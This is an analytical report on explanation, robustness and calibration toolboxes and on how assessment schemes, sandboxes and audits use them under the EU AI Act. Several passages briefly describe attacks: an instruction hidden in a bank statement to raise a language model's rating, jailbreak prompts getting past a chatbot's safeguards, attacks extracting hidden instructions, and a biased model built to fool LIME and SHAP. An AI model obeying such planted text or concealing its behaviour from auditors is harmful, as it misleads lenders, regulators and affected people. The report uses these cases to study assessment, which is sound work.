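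Freezing the system is harder if part of it belongs to another company. Suppose the bank adds a general-purpose language model that reads applicants' bank statements and rates the stability of their income from 0 to 1. The network uses this rating as a 21st feature. All three results now cover less of the system:

- **Attribution:** Kernel SHAP can report that the rating lowered an applicant's score by 0.05, but not why the rating was low.
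- **Robust accuracy:** PGD can change the rating by 0.05. An applicant who hid an instruction to the language model in a bank statement might raise it from 0.2 to 0.9.
- **Calibration:** if the supplier updates the language model, the same statement may get a different rating, and the bank will have to measure calibration again.

Captum could help to explain the rating if the supplier reports word probabilities, but ART, Foolbox and CleverHans are little help with hidden instructions.

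### Someone other than the provider can check it

If the bank's file includes the 35 altered applications that turned a refusal into an approval, an examiner can check them by submitting each one to the network. The overall 71 percent figure is harder to confirm because it also depends on attacks that failed.

Attributions are much harder for an outsider to judge. Bordt and colleagues trained a breast cancer classifier that was right 96 percent of the time, then trained it again on random labels. The SHAP explanations from the two versions were hard to tell apart. An examiner who saw only the explanations might not notice that one model had learned nothing about cancer.

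An examiner therefore needs to query the model, at least to confirm that the explanations relate to it. Bordt and colleagues argue that the explanations are then redundant, because the examiner can test the model's decisions directly. For example, an examiner could submit 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and count how often the decisions differ. The bank would have no reason to choose an explanation that exposed discrimination, and Slack and colleagues showed that a discriminatory model can be built so that LIME and SHAP do not reveal the discrimination.

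Access to the source code and training data would let the examiner rule out outright manipulation of the explanations, but it wouldn't show which of several reasonable explanations was correct. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that more research is needed on how much of the law an examiner can check through queries alone.

Their argument is convincing for a regulator who can run tests, but less so for the refused applicant. She can't query the network and may have no other information about the decision, so even an imperfect explanation could help her spot an error in her credit record. An attribution may be worth giving her even if it is weak evidence for a regulator.

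The examiner also has to know that the model under test is the one the bank uses. If the bank hands over the network's file, the examiner can check this easily. The bank records a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if any weight changes, and the examiner compares the fingerprints. If the examiner can only send queries to the bank's server, the bank could answer with a different model. Companies may insist on withholding direct access to protect trade secrets, and Marino and Lane describe verification without it as an open problem.

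Because the bank does its own conformity assessment, an outsider may not look at the file until something goes wrong. By then the bank may have replaced both the network and the toolbox, and it can repeat the tests only if it kept the old versions, the test data and all the settings.

### What the three results add to the technical file

| Result | What it adds | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
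| Attribution | An example of how the network weighs an applicant's features against a stated baseline | A comparison with random features, the effect of the bankruptcy rule, and changes that would have led to approval |
| Robust accuracy of 71 percent | Specific altered applications that the network gets wrong | An attack limited to lies an applicant could tell, results for defaulters alone, and a separate test of errors and changing economic conditions |
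| ECE of 0.03 | No sign of a large average error among past borrowers | More borrowers near the cut-off, results for different groups, and evidence about people the loan officers would have refused |

The bank can supply most of the last column itself. For three-year loans, however, it would not have the full calibration data until three years after making the loans, because borrowers near the cut-off count only once they have repaid or defaulted.

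## Schemes that put the toolboxes inside an assessment

The bank in the previous section chose its own tests and settings and decided what counted as a good result. Several projects try to put such tests inside an organised assessment, where someone else supplies the questions or checks the answers. Of these, the Swiss scheme described in *AI Assessment in Practice* (Frischknecht-Gruber, Denzel and colleagues, 2025) uses the toolboxes most heavily. Researchers at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) built it with CertX between November 2022 and December 2024, on a budget of 753,657 Swiss francs (ZHAW's *certAInty*).

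### From 38 documents to 50 tested methods

The team started from 38 laws, standards and guidance documents, including publications by ISO, the engineering association IEEE and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). They turned these into objectives, which state what an applicant for a certificate should achieve. Each objective comes with means of compliance: processes to follow, documents to write or technical methods to apply.

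| Aspect | Objectives | Means of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| General | 5 | 14 |
| Human oversight | 62 | 65 |
| Transparency | 29 | 53 |
| Reliability | 36 | 105 |
| Safety | 2 | 6 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 17 |

These add up to 139 objectives and 260 means of compliance, but the numbers depend on the version of the scheme. *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems* (Denzel, Brunner and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 230 objectives, and an early version had 44 for reliability alone. A certificate would therefore have to name the scheme version as well as the software versions. Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues plan to add data governance next, followed by fairness and privacy.

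For reliability, Billeter, Brunner and colleagues (2024) identified 95 technical methods and more than 55 metrics, then selected 50 methods and 35 metrics for testing. *A Certification Scheme for Artificial Intelligence based Systems* lists the selection criteria as relevance, running time, and the information and computing resources a method needs. These are sensible criteria for a certifier with limited time, but they omit how well a method detects the fault it is supposed to detect. AttackBench found that this varies greatly, even between two versions of the same attack.

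The applicant first has to define the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it should work. Reliability tests then cover ordinary conditions, harsher conditions that the system should still withstand, and inputs from outside the domain. For a camera on a building site, these might be light rain, thick fog and a photograph taken indoors. The scheme also requires an assessment of the model's uncertainty. It places adversarial attacks partly under reliability, whereas Article 15 of the AI Act puts them under cybersecurity, so a provider would have to reclassify some results for its technical file.

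CertX can track all this in Jira, a common task-management program. Each objective is an entry with its means of compliance beneath it, and the certifier copies the whole set for each client. The technical tests run in separate software. When a developer changes the model's code or data, this software retrains the model, runs the tests and stores the results with the versions that produced them. Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues took most of the methods from Captum, Alibi, AIX360, ART and UQ360, and the rest from code published with research papers.

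Either the developer or the certifier can run the tests, and a company can run them on its own computers to keep its data in-house. This arrangement makes old results much easier to reproduce. But if a test uses a weak attack, the software may store the same overstated robustness figure after every run.

### One objective, followed down to a number

One of the reliability objectives is for the applicant to define metrics for the system's performance. The applicant also sets the performance target, because the three means of compliance are to choose suitable metrics for each task, define the expected performance on the training, validation and test data, and justify the choice of metrics.

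Billeter and colleagues followed this objective through a trial on a model that finds vehicles in photographs of building sites. They call the use case hypothetical, and its 12,963 images came from public datasets. As metrics they chose precision (how many of the detections are right) and recall (how many of the real vehicles the model finds). They added two scores that depend on how well the box the model draws around a vehicle matches the correct one:

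$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area where the two boxes overlap}}{\text{total area the two boxes cover}}$$

The target was an average precision above 90 percent across the seven vehicle types. Billeter and colleagues write that they set it arbitrarily, because they wanted to demonstrate the assessment rather than build the best possible detector. They trained the model until it exceeded the target on the validation images. The table shows its results on the test images.

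| Vehicle | Share of all labelled vehicles | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dump truck | 23% | 85% | 62% |
| Loader | 19% | 95% | 85% |
| Excavator | 25% | 94% | 85% |
| Roller | 19% | 85% | 95% |
| Mobile crane | 3% | 75% | 59% |
| Bulldozer | 6% | 89% | 97% |
| Grader | 5% | 87% | 96% |

Average precision is 87 percent, so the model fell short of its target, though the paper doesn't mention this. The target also didn't cover recall. A model that met it could still miss 38 percent of dump trucks, which would be a serious fault if the system were meant to prevent collisions. The figures for mobile cranes are rough because the test images contain only about 23 cranes.

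The two box scores appear to contain a mistake. One counts a detection as correct if the IoU is at least 0.5, while the other averages over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Stricter thresholds can't improve a score, but for six of the seven vehicles the stricter score is higher, by 24 percentage points for dump trucks. Swapped labels would explain those six but not the seventh, the roller. A certifier would need to catch this sort of error in an applicant's file, and no toolbox checks for it.

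For a second objective, Billeter and colleagues applied 13 kinds of disturbance to the images, including blur, rotation, snow, fog and dust. Performance fell significantly, most of all when they combined several. The objective requires the applicant to define target ranges for such conditions, which the researchers left as the next step.

### The skin-lesion trial

Denzel and colleagues applied the scheme to a neural network that classifies photographs of skin lesions, using a public dataset of 25,331 images in nine diagnostic categories. CertX's industrial partners had supplied real systems for validating the methods but wanted to remain anonymous, so the published example is unrelated to them.

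To assess reliability, the team specified electronic noise and changes in brightness as the disturbances a skin camera might produce. They simulated each level of disturbance 1,000 times on every test image, then measured accuracy, expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score.

| Disturbance | Accuracy, with reported 95% interval | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, lower level | 71.3% ± 13 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
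| Noise, higher level | 69.7% ± 21 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Brightness, lower level | 72.6% ± 7 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Brightness, higher level | 71.1% ± 15 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Both, lower level | 69.1% ± 29 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Both, higher level | 67.5% ± 35 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

Average accuracy varies by only about five percentage points, but calibration error more than doubles between the mildest and harshest rows. A doctor who relied on the network's confidence would be misled more often when a photograph was noisy and badly lit, and a test of accuracy alone would barely show it. This is a good reason to set separate objectives for performance and uncertainty.

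The intervals are harder to interpret because the widest extends to 102.5 percent, which is impossible for an accuracy. The table also lacks a row for undisturbed images, so a reader can't calculate how much the disturbances reduced accuracy. Denzel and colleagues say an assessor should compare the results with the applicant's performance goals, but they give none for this network, so an assessor couldn't decide whether it passes.

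The transparency part of the scheme starts with identifying who needs an explanation. Denzel and colleagues decided that doctors need explanations of single images, while developers also need to understand the model as a whole. For the doctors they chose SHAP, and they report that its map of one malignant melanoma seemed to fit the usual warning signs, such as an uneven border. This tests whether the explanation looks sensible, not whether it is faithful to the model. They also call SHAP relatively intuitive for lay people, but in the survey by Kaur and colleagues, few data scientists could say what a single-case chart represented.

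For developers, they generated images that show which visual features most strongly lead the network to predict malignancy. The images from a properly trained network looked clearly different from those from a misconfigured one. This is better evidence than the melanoma map because it shows that the method's output changes when the model is faulty.

Neither trial includes an adversarial attack, even though ART is one of the scheme's main sources of methods. Neither applies a pass mark from the law, a standard or the certifier. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches companies' answers to compliance questionnaires for typical gaps. One gap on its list is measuring a metric without a formal threshold for accepting the result, as the skin-lesion trial does.

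According to ZHAW, CertX nevertheless now bases its commercial services on the scheme. CertX has since become part of the testing company SGS and will be the main assessor in RobustifAI, a three-year EU project on reliable generative AI (SGS's *CertX Selected for the EU’s EUR 7.3 Million RobustifAI Project* (2025)). That work will probably need new objectives, because the scheme needs further requirements and methods for large language models, as Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues acknowledge.

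### Who sets the target and who runs the test

Other projects divide the work between providers, assessors and software in different ways.

| Project | Who chooses the tests or target | Who runs the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss scheme | The applicant, with review by the certifier | The applicant or the certifier |
| AI Verify | The company, from a set menu of tests | The company |
| Dioptra | The user | The user |
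| COMPL-AI | The makers fix the tests but set no legal pass mark | Anyone with access to the model |
| AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator | The tester and provider, though the authority can require a minimum | Usually an outside tester |
| Governance-as-Code | The company, subject to a minimum | Software, before each release |

AI Verify, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, combines a checklist of company procedures with technical tests from existing open-source tools. The original version used SHAP for explanations, ART for robustness, and the AIF360 and Fairlearn libraries for fairness. The authority doesn't certify the result. AI Verify sets no ethical standards, and a completed report doesn't guarantee that a system is safe or free of bias. A company can show the report to customers, who have to decide for themselves whether the figures are good enough.

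Dioptra, from the US standards agency NIST, is a testbed in which a tester combines a model, a dataset, an attack and perhaps a defence. It records each run so that someone else can repeat it. Several of its example experiments use attacks from ART. As in its risk management framework, NIST leaves users to decide what result is acceptable.

EASA's MLEAP project, which ended in 2024, evaluated test methods to learn which could support a means of compliance. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis studied ways to judge whether training data are representative and whether a model generalises and is robust. They tried the methods on aviation examples, including speech recognition for air traffic control. Evaluating the methods first seems right, because a regulator who knows how often a method fails can decide how much weight to give its results.

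Developers can also assess their own systems against another organisation's catalogue of requirements. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes a full cycle of self-assessment using a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The system assessed was EmoPy, an open-source program that recognises emotions in faces and forms part of an art installation. Earlier attempts had found gaps between the system and the catalogue's requirements, so the researchers modified the system to close them. Their technical tests revealed reliability problems that an assessment based only on documents could have missed.

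COMPL-AI fixes the tests in advance, but only for language models. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a translation of the AI Act into 18 technical requirements and 27 benchmarks. Its makers tested 12 well-known models and found shortcomings, particularly in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness (OECD's *COMPL-AI*). A fixed set of tests lets users compare models, which they can't do under the Swiss scheme if each applicant chooses its own metrics. The drawback is that a medical chatbot and a homework helper are given the same tests. The makers also produced the translation themselves, so a high score carries no legal weight.

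### Testing under a regulator's supervision

Under the AI Act, every EU country must have at least one regulatory sandbox by August 2027. In a sandbox, a provider develops or tests a system under an authority's supervision before selling it. At the end, the authority writes an exit report, which the provider can use to support an audit. Under the Act, the EU's AI Office is also expected to collect findings from sandboxes in different countries, which is difficult if every test tool produces results in its own format.

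Buscemi and colleagues built the Configurator to solve this problem. The process has five steps:

1. The provider fills in a questionnaire about the system, and a language model turns the answers into a standard profile that people can correct.
2. The tester and provider pick tests from a catalogue.
3. They choose what each participant will see, since a lawyer and an engineer need different charts.
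4. The software runs the tests and converts all results to a common format.
5. It generates a report that the authority can attach to its own.

At the time of the paper, the catalogue had ten working test modules. Some test language models, for example for resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety rules). Others cover older kinds of model and include explanations and checks for changing data.

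Buscemi and colleagues tried parts of the Configurator on an Italian start-up's chatbot, which helps companies write the risk assessments that EU data protection law requires. Hostile prompts from the StrongREJECT set got past the chatbot's safeguards in what they describe as a non-trivial share of cases. The developers added protections, and the chatbot did better in a second run. The resulting report became an appendix to the official exit report, so a test from an open-source tool did end up in a document that an assessor issued, although a project consortium stood in for the public authority.

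The paper doesn't give the success rates before or after the fix, so a reader can't tell how large the improvement was. The pilot ran its tests outside the Configurator's own test engine and without the system meant to make records tamper-evident. The technical, legal and subject experts also interpreted the same results differently, which a common format can't prevent.

Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge a conflict of interest in the second step. A provider that helps choose the tests can make its system look good by leaving out the ones it would fail, without misreporting anything. They propose listing the selected tests in the final report so that an authority can see what is missing. This helps only if the authority knows which tests to expect. They leave open whether the provider, the tester or the authority should have the final say.

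### Turning articles into automatic checks

A developer who updates a system every week can't meet with a certifier each time. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) proposes writing the AI Act's technical requirements as 43 checks that a program can pass or fail. Some run before a release, others determine whether the release goes ahead, and the rest run while the system is in use. Each check produces a record that names the relevant article of the Act.

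Since Article 15 gives no number for robustness, Paul and Nandy have the company calculate one:

$$\tau_{\text{deploy}} = \max\bigl(\tau_{\text{floor}},\; \tau_{\text{baseline}} - \delta\bigr)$$

Here $\tau_{\text{baseline}}$ is the robustness the provider claims in its technical documentation, $\delta$ is the largest drop the company will tolerate, and $\tau_{\text{floor}}$ is a minimum for the field. Suppose the provider claims that a chatbot withstands 95 percent of attacks, the tolerated drop is 3 points, and the floor is 90 percent. The chatbot then has to withstand at least 92 percent. If the provider had claimed only 85 percent, the floor would apply, and the chatbot would have to withstand at least 90 percent.

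A modest claim therefore leads to an easier test, and the floor is the only real safeguard. Paul and Nandy propose taking the floor from a published benchmark, or from a harmonised standard once one exists. The robustness standard is delayed, so for now the company has to choose the benchmark. The scheme's advantage over an ordinary test report is that it records all three inputs and their sources, so an assessor can dispute them.

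Paul and Nandy test for bias in a similar way. Software sends a chatbot the same request many times, changing only a hint about the user, such as age or income. It then measures eight features of the answers, including how cautious they are and how many specific figures they contain. After correcting for the number of tests, it checks whether any feature differs between groups by more than chance would explain. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the method will miss any bias that the eight features don't capture.

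They tried the checks on two systems that experts had also audited by hand. One was an advisory chatbot that answered 12,000 questions a day. The checks found all eight problems from the manual audit, in 18 hours of work instead of 72. One problem was that weekly updates to the chatbot's reference documents had raised its rate of invented answers from 3.2 to 7.1 percent over six weeks. Nobody had reassessed the system, because the model had not changed. A toolbox result from the day of release would not have shown this increase either.

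In a test with 200 attacks, 23 percent revealed the chatbot's hidden instructions and 8 percent produced advice it was supposed to refuse. Paul and Nandy report that both results failed the threshold but don't give its value, a strange omission in a paper about declaring thresholds openly. The labour saving is promising, but two systems are a small sample. As Paul and Nandy point out, the "problems" are failures under their own reading of the Act. A court might read it differently.

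### Toolboxes with accountability in mind

The makers of some newer toolboxes have thought about auditors from the start. Data scientists at the Dutch national police developed and use the Explabox, which *The Explabox* (2024) describes as a toolkit for models that classify or score text. An analysis has four steps:

- **Explore:** describe the data, for example how long the texts are and how many belong to each class.
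- **Examine:** measure the model's performance and list the texts it gets wrong.
- **Explain:** apply methods such as LIME, Kernel SHAP and anchors to single predictions, or pick typical examples to summarise the whole dataset.
- **Expose:** change the texts, for instance by adding typos or switching to capital letters, and compare results for groups such as men and women.

The police team found fault with existing tools as a group, including AIX360 and Alibi. They said that some don't run on recent versions of Python or produce reproducible results, that many only explain models or only test them, and that the tools offer too little choice in how to present findings to different people. The Explabox puts everything behind one interface and can produce a fixed report. It still has the weaknesses of the methods inside it, such as LIME's dependence on its settings.

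The library calibrated_explanations attaches an uncertainty interval to the prediction and to each feature's contribution, which can help with human oversight. For example, if the bank refuses loans below an 80 percent chance of repayment and an applicant's interval runs from 74 to 86 percent, the software can send the case to a loan officer. The library also suggests changes that would alter the decision, much like a counterfactual explanation.

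Its makers have written a guide that goes through the AI Act article by article, with sample code for each. A checklist marks seven of eight articles as "Covered" and the eighth, on record-keeping, as partially covered. But the guide opens with a disclaimer that there is no guarantee any authority will accept the library's output as meeting a legal obligation, and that compliance is a question for a lawyer.

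The disclaimer is wise because the checklist overstates what the library covers. It marks Article 15 as covered, but a later part of the guide says the library does not protect against adversarial attacks and recommends testing with ART. The guide also places the right to an explanation in Article 50 instead of Article 86. Article 50 deals with matters such as telling people that they are talking to a machine.

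The sample code for Article 15 has a more serious problem. It is supposed to measure how often the library's intervals contain the true value, but it checks whether they contain the library's own estimate, which they normally do. The code would therefore report coverage close to 100 percent whether the model was good or bad. If a company copied the code into its technical file, the resulting figure would be worthless as evidence, even though it was precise and linked to the right article.

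### Official catalogues and faulty methods

Governments and international bodies also publish toolkits and catalogues to help companies find such software. In December 2023 the World Privacy Forum, an American non-profit, reviewed 18 official tools for governing AI in a report called *Risky Analysis*. More than 38 percent mentioned, recommended or included at least one method that the group considered faulty or unsuitable. The three methods were SHAP, LIME and a rule of thumb from US employment law for spotting discrimination in hiring. Some tools applied that rule far outside its original setting.

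Slack and colleagues' experiment, which hid a model's racial bias from LIME and SHAP, supports the group's concern. A company that finds SHAP in an official toolkit may reasonably assume that a regulator trusts it. But removing SHAP would go too far, since in the FinRegLab experiment it picked out the features behind a credit refusal much better than chance. A warning next to the entry about what the method can't detect would be more useful.

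Catalogue operators can reply that a listing is not a recommendation. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs one of the best-known catalogues. Its entry for COMPL-AI largely describes the project in its makers' terms and invites users to submit their experiences. A catalogue that listed only thoroughly tested methods would be short and soon out of date, and would need experts to do the testing.

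So far, the Configurator's catalogue contains only modules that Buscemi and colleagues have checked themselves. They don't consider this sustainable if the catalogue is to cover every sector under the AI Act. They plan to add a tier of outside tools that have passed a published checklist and another of unchecked tools, listed without endorsement. They haven't decided who should confirm that a tool really tests what a given article of the Act requires, or how readers of a report would know that a result came from an unchecked tool.

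## Why the toolboxes were built apart from certification

Most of the schemes in the previous section had to fit existing toolboxes into an assessment. Forster and colleagues observed that the toolboxes and the certification frameworks had developed largely separately, but they didn't examine why. Bad timing is the obvious reason, but the toolbox makers' aims, their incentives and the habits of standards bodies also contributed. None of the four explains the separation by itself.

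### Timing

| Year | Toolboxes released | Law and standards |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | CleverHans | EU adopts the GDPR |
| 2017 | Foolbox | |
| 2018 | ART | GDPR starts to apply |
| 2019 | InterpretML, Alibi, AIX360, Captum | |
| 2021 | UQ360, Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox | Commission proposes the AI Act (April); CEN and CENELEC set up their AI committee, JTC 21 |
| 2022 | MIT Lincoln Laboratory's Responsible AI Toolbox | |
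| 2023 | | Commission requests standards for the Act (May) |
| 2024 | | AI Act enters into force (August) |
| 2026 | | Official Journal cites the first standard (October) |

Seven of the ten toolboxes came out by the end of 2019, so their makers couldn't have designed them around the AI Act. Even someone building a toolbox today would have no finished robustness standard to follow.

Timing is a less convincing reason why the explanation tools were built apart from certification. American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and all four explanation toolboxes appeared after the GDPR became law. AIX360's main example is a bank's loan decisions, but the example doesn't include the regulator.

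Timing doesn't explain why the gap has lasted either. ART's developers kept releasing new versions for more than four years after the Commission's proposal, so they had time to respond to it. The calibrated_explanations guide to the Act contains mistakes, but it shows that toolbox makers can address the law without waiting for a standard.

### Who the makers built for, and who paid

Nicolae and colleagues designed ART for researchers who run large experiments to benchmark new attacks or defences, and for developers who build secure applications. CleverHans and Captum were designed for similar users.

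A tool can serve these people well and still be unsuitable for an assessor. Suppose two models have true robust accuracies of 40 and 30 percent, but a weak attack gives estimates of 55 and 45 percent. A researcher comparing the models still correctly learns which is more robust, but an assessor with a pass mark of 50 percent approves the first model when it should have failed. Weak attacks can also change the ranking, for example when a defence hides the gradient, but researchers can often tolerate an error that affects both sides of a comparison. A developer debugging a model can tolerate even more error, because each failure the tool finds is useful even if it misses many others.

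IBM Research acknowledges partial support for ART from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, which lists ART among the products of its GARD programme. In its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, DARPA asked for "revolutionary advances in science, devices, or systems". That wording favours novelty over maintenance, but DARPA uses it in many calls, so it reveals little about GARD in particular.

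DARPA did care about evaluation. According to the programme's web page, DARPA's *GARD*, tests of robustness often relied on simplistic measures that might have little to do with security. GARD therefore also paid for Armory, a testbed for repeatable evaluations of defences. But DARPA still intended this work for researchers. In DARPA's announcement (2021), programme manager Bruce Draper said the aim was to help them test their defences and exchange ideas openly, as cryptographers do.

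Defence funding could not have shaped ART's original design, because IBM released the toolbox before GARD began. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, Draper says GARD built on an existing IBM library and "made it better".

### What earns credit

A researcher can publish a new attack but will rarely get a paper out of checking that an old one still works after a software update. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, studied 28 robustness tools, and their findings are consistent with this. At least 20 came from academic groups, and 20 had an associated research paper. Releases of new tools peaked in 2019. In January 2026, only five of the projects had changed their main code in the previous 180 days. Of the 20 that began before 2023, only ART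 and SecML Malware, which tests malware detectors, had done so.

Owotogbe and colleagues suggest that work on research tools may slow once the paper is published or the funding ends. Their data can't confirm this, because some of the inactive tools may just be finished. Company backing doesn't seem to keep tools active, since five of the seven industry tools in their table were inactive or archived.

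A toolbox's popularity is not a reliable sign that it is maintained. DeepSec, the platform in which Carlini found several errors in 2019, has only five recorded code changes, all from that year, yet 18 more people bookmarked it on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2025.

Companies can benefit from giving tools away even if no auditor ever accepts the results. Facebook developed both PyTorch and Captum, and a good explanation library makes PyTorch more attractive to developers. The bodies that host the tools also look mainly at adoption. When ART reached the top tier of the Linux Foundation's AI projects in February 2022, the director of LF AI & Data cited its open governance, large-scale adoption and integration with other projects. These are good signs that a project will survive, but a project with all three could still contain an attack that fails to find most adversarial examples.

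### The part played by standards

Standards bodies have a good reason not to name methods. ISO normally reviews a standard every five years. In the five years after the first release of CleverHans, researchers moved from the FGSM attack to PGD and then to AutoAttack. A standard from 2016 might well have prescribed FGSM, and companies could have gone on using it to certify models that PGD defeats completely. But without named methods, toolbox developers find little in the standards to implement.

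Reading them can also cost money, and writing them takes time. These obstacles probably matter to the volunteers who maintain a university's library, but they are a weak explanation for IBM, Microsoft and Meta, which between them made six of the ten toolboxes and could easily afford the documents and the staff to sit on committees.

It is harder to establish whether toolbox authors are missing from those committees. CEN-CENELEC lists industry, small companies, academia and campaign groups among the participants in JTC 21, but doesn't say how many write testing software. A newcomer would have had little chance to influence the latest drafts, because in October 2025 the two organisations' technical boards asked JTC 21 to hand six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts who were already active. Anyone can still comment during the public enquiry.

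### FactSheets and care labels

Toolbox development and certification were never wholly separate. In August 2018, a few months after IBM released ART, IBM researchers proposed in *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) that suppliers of AI services should publish declarations of conformity like those in other industries, based on the supplier's own tests, and set out a form for doing so. Seven of the paper's thirteen authors also co-wrote the paper that introduced IBM's fairness toolbox, AI Fairness 360, and Bellamy later worked on AIX360.

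The form for suppliers covers mostly the same topics as IBM's toolboxes. It has questions about how the service explains its outputs, whether anyone has checked the explanations with people, what happens when the data change, and which attacks the supplier used to test robustness.

Arnold and colleagues also recognised the problem the AI Act still has. They argued that suppliers shouldn't choose their own metrics and test conditions, because they might pick ones that make the service look good. They wanted these defined precisely enough for customers to repeat the tests, which could make outside testing unnecessary. But they knew of no standard for testing a model on changing data, and they thought interpretability had no satisfactory measure and might never have one.

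A FactSheet was therefore a declaration of conformity with no set requirements behind it. The sample forms show how little such a declaration can commit a supplier to. An invented company that verifies fingerprints reports several error rates on a public dataset, but answers "No" when asked whether its outputs are explainable and "Proprietary" when asked how it monitors changes in performance. A customer learns something from these answers, but nobody could use them to decide whether the service passes.

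*Yes we care!* (Morik, Kotthaus and colleagues, 2022) approached certification from the research side. It proposed labels for machine-learning methods, modelled on clothing care labels, for people who want to use a model without studying how it works. Software would run each method's implementation on test data and check whether it stays within the limits that theory predicts. This is close to the check that attack libraries lack, although the researchers demonstrated it on a very different kind of model, Markov random fields, which represent the probabilities of many related variables.

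Morik and colleagues also compare machine learning with privacy, where they say research on data analysis and the GDPR advanced together. They say nothing similar had happened for machine-learning models. If they are right, the separation wasn't inevitable. Two other projects also suggest this, since a public authority helped shape Singapore's AI Verify from the start, and the certifier CertX did the same for the Swiss scheme.

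### What auditors do instead

In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) catalogued 390 tools for auditing AI and interviewed 35 auditors and audit-tool developers at 24 organisations. Their broad definition of a tool includes checklists and statements of principle.

| Purpose | Number of tools |
|---|---|
| Setting and managing standards | 184 |
| Analysing performance, including robustness and explanations | 116 |
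| Discovering harms | 43 |
| Collecting data about a system | 42 |
| Campaigning for changes | 13 |
| Giving auditors access to models and data | 12 |
| Communicating results | 2 |

The categories overlap, so the numbers add up to more than 390. ART, Foolbox and AIX360 belong in the second row. An auditor has plenty of ways to measure a model but few ways to find out whom it harms, explain the results to the public or get the company to change anything.

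The separation also shows in the catalogue, where only 8 percent of the tools for standards came with any code or data, while most tools in every other category did. People who set requirements tend to produce documents rather than software, which tends to come from people who measure models. One interviewee from a start-up described a gap in culture or communication between compliance staff and engineers. Another, from a campaigning organisation, didn't know what auditors were supposed to measure even when a law set the goal.

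Auditors often built their own tools or heavily adapted existing ones. A government auditor thought ready-made software would only complicate the work. An internal auditor's reason was more political. Because the team had built the infrastructure for testing algorithms, colleagues couldn't simply ask someone else for a second opinion. A better toolbox might not have persuaded that team to use it. Other auditors doubted the methods. Researchers have criticised SHAP, the most popular performance tool on GitHub, as easy to misuse.

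Ojewale and colleagues recruited their interviewees largely through their own contacts, and 22 of the 27 interviews were with people in North America. European certifiers who work with the AI Act may have different habits.

A larger survey, *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), gives some idea of how common custom tools are, but its best-known figures need correcting. Ojewale and colleagues cite it as showing that 62 percent of 152 audit practitioners used existing tools and 7 percent followed a standardised framework. The survey received 152 responses, but only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit. The 62 percent is what remains after subtracting the 38 percent who said they used none of the ready-made tools on a list. The paper's examples of these tools, such as AI Fairness 360, are mostly for fairness, so we can infer little from the figure about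 ART or Captum. Testing a system against adversarial use was one of the four least common methods, used by under 40 percent.

The survey also suggests that the gap exists partly because few companies wanted the evidence. Auditors ranked clients' reluctance to be audited and the cost of an audit as their two biggest barriers. Several people told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that companies feared legal trouble if they looked for problems and found them. Before the law required proof of robustness, a toolbox designed to supply it would have had few customers.

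Demand is now growing, but it may not lead to more careful measurement. According to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), the main forces behind the new audit industry are traditional auditors, standardisation, share prices and venture capital. None of these gives anyone an obvious reason to check attack libraries for bugs.

### A gap to close, or a division of labour

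Ojewale and colleagues see the current situation as a failure that money and organisation could fix. They want shared infrastructure instead of separate toolkits, including a central collection of tools alongside official guidance, help choosing between tools, and long-term funding for maintenance. One interviewee suggested putting expiry dates on tools. Another, at a large technology company, wanted regulators to state a legal minimum in plain language and then add technically feasible ways to meet it. Toolbox developers could implement those methods, which the AI Act leaves to standards that mostly don't exist yet.

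There is also a case for keeping research tools and certification apart. Arnold and colleagues warned that requiring outside checks before the requirements had matured could hold back a young industry. Cathy O'Neil, who runs an auditing company, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that she feared the law would define an audit too narrowly. In their survey, 47 percent of respondents favoured an explicit legal definition and 53 percent preferred standards and guidelines.

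Certification could also make the tools harder to improve. If hundreds of certificates had relied on ART's PGD attack before version 1.18.0 corrected it, new results could have been stricter than old ones, and companies renewing their certificates might have objected.

This is a good reason to leave the toolboxes free to change, but not to leave assessors to pick a version on their own. In cryptography, which Draper used as a model for GARD, researchers can attack any cipher and publish what they break. Separately, NIST approves a limited set of algorithms, and accredited laboratories check products against known answers before federal agencies may rely on them. Robustness testing has the open research but no equivalent system of approval and checking.

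As a modest start, Owotogbe and colleagues propose that a company relying on a robustness test record the tool's version and settings, and whether anyone was still maintaining it when the test was run. An assessor could then repeat the test, but would still not know whether that version of the attack was effective. AttackBench addresses that question, but it is a research project, and certifiers do not have to consider its results.
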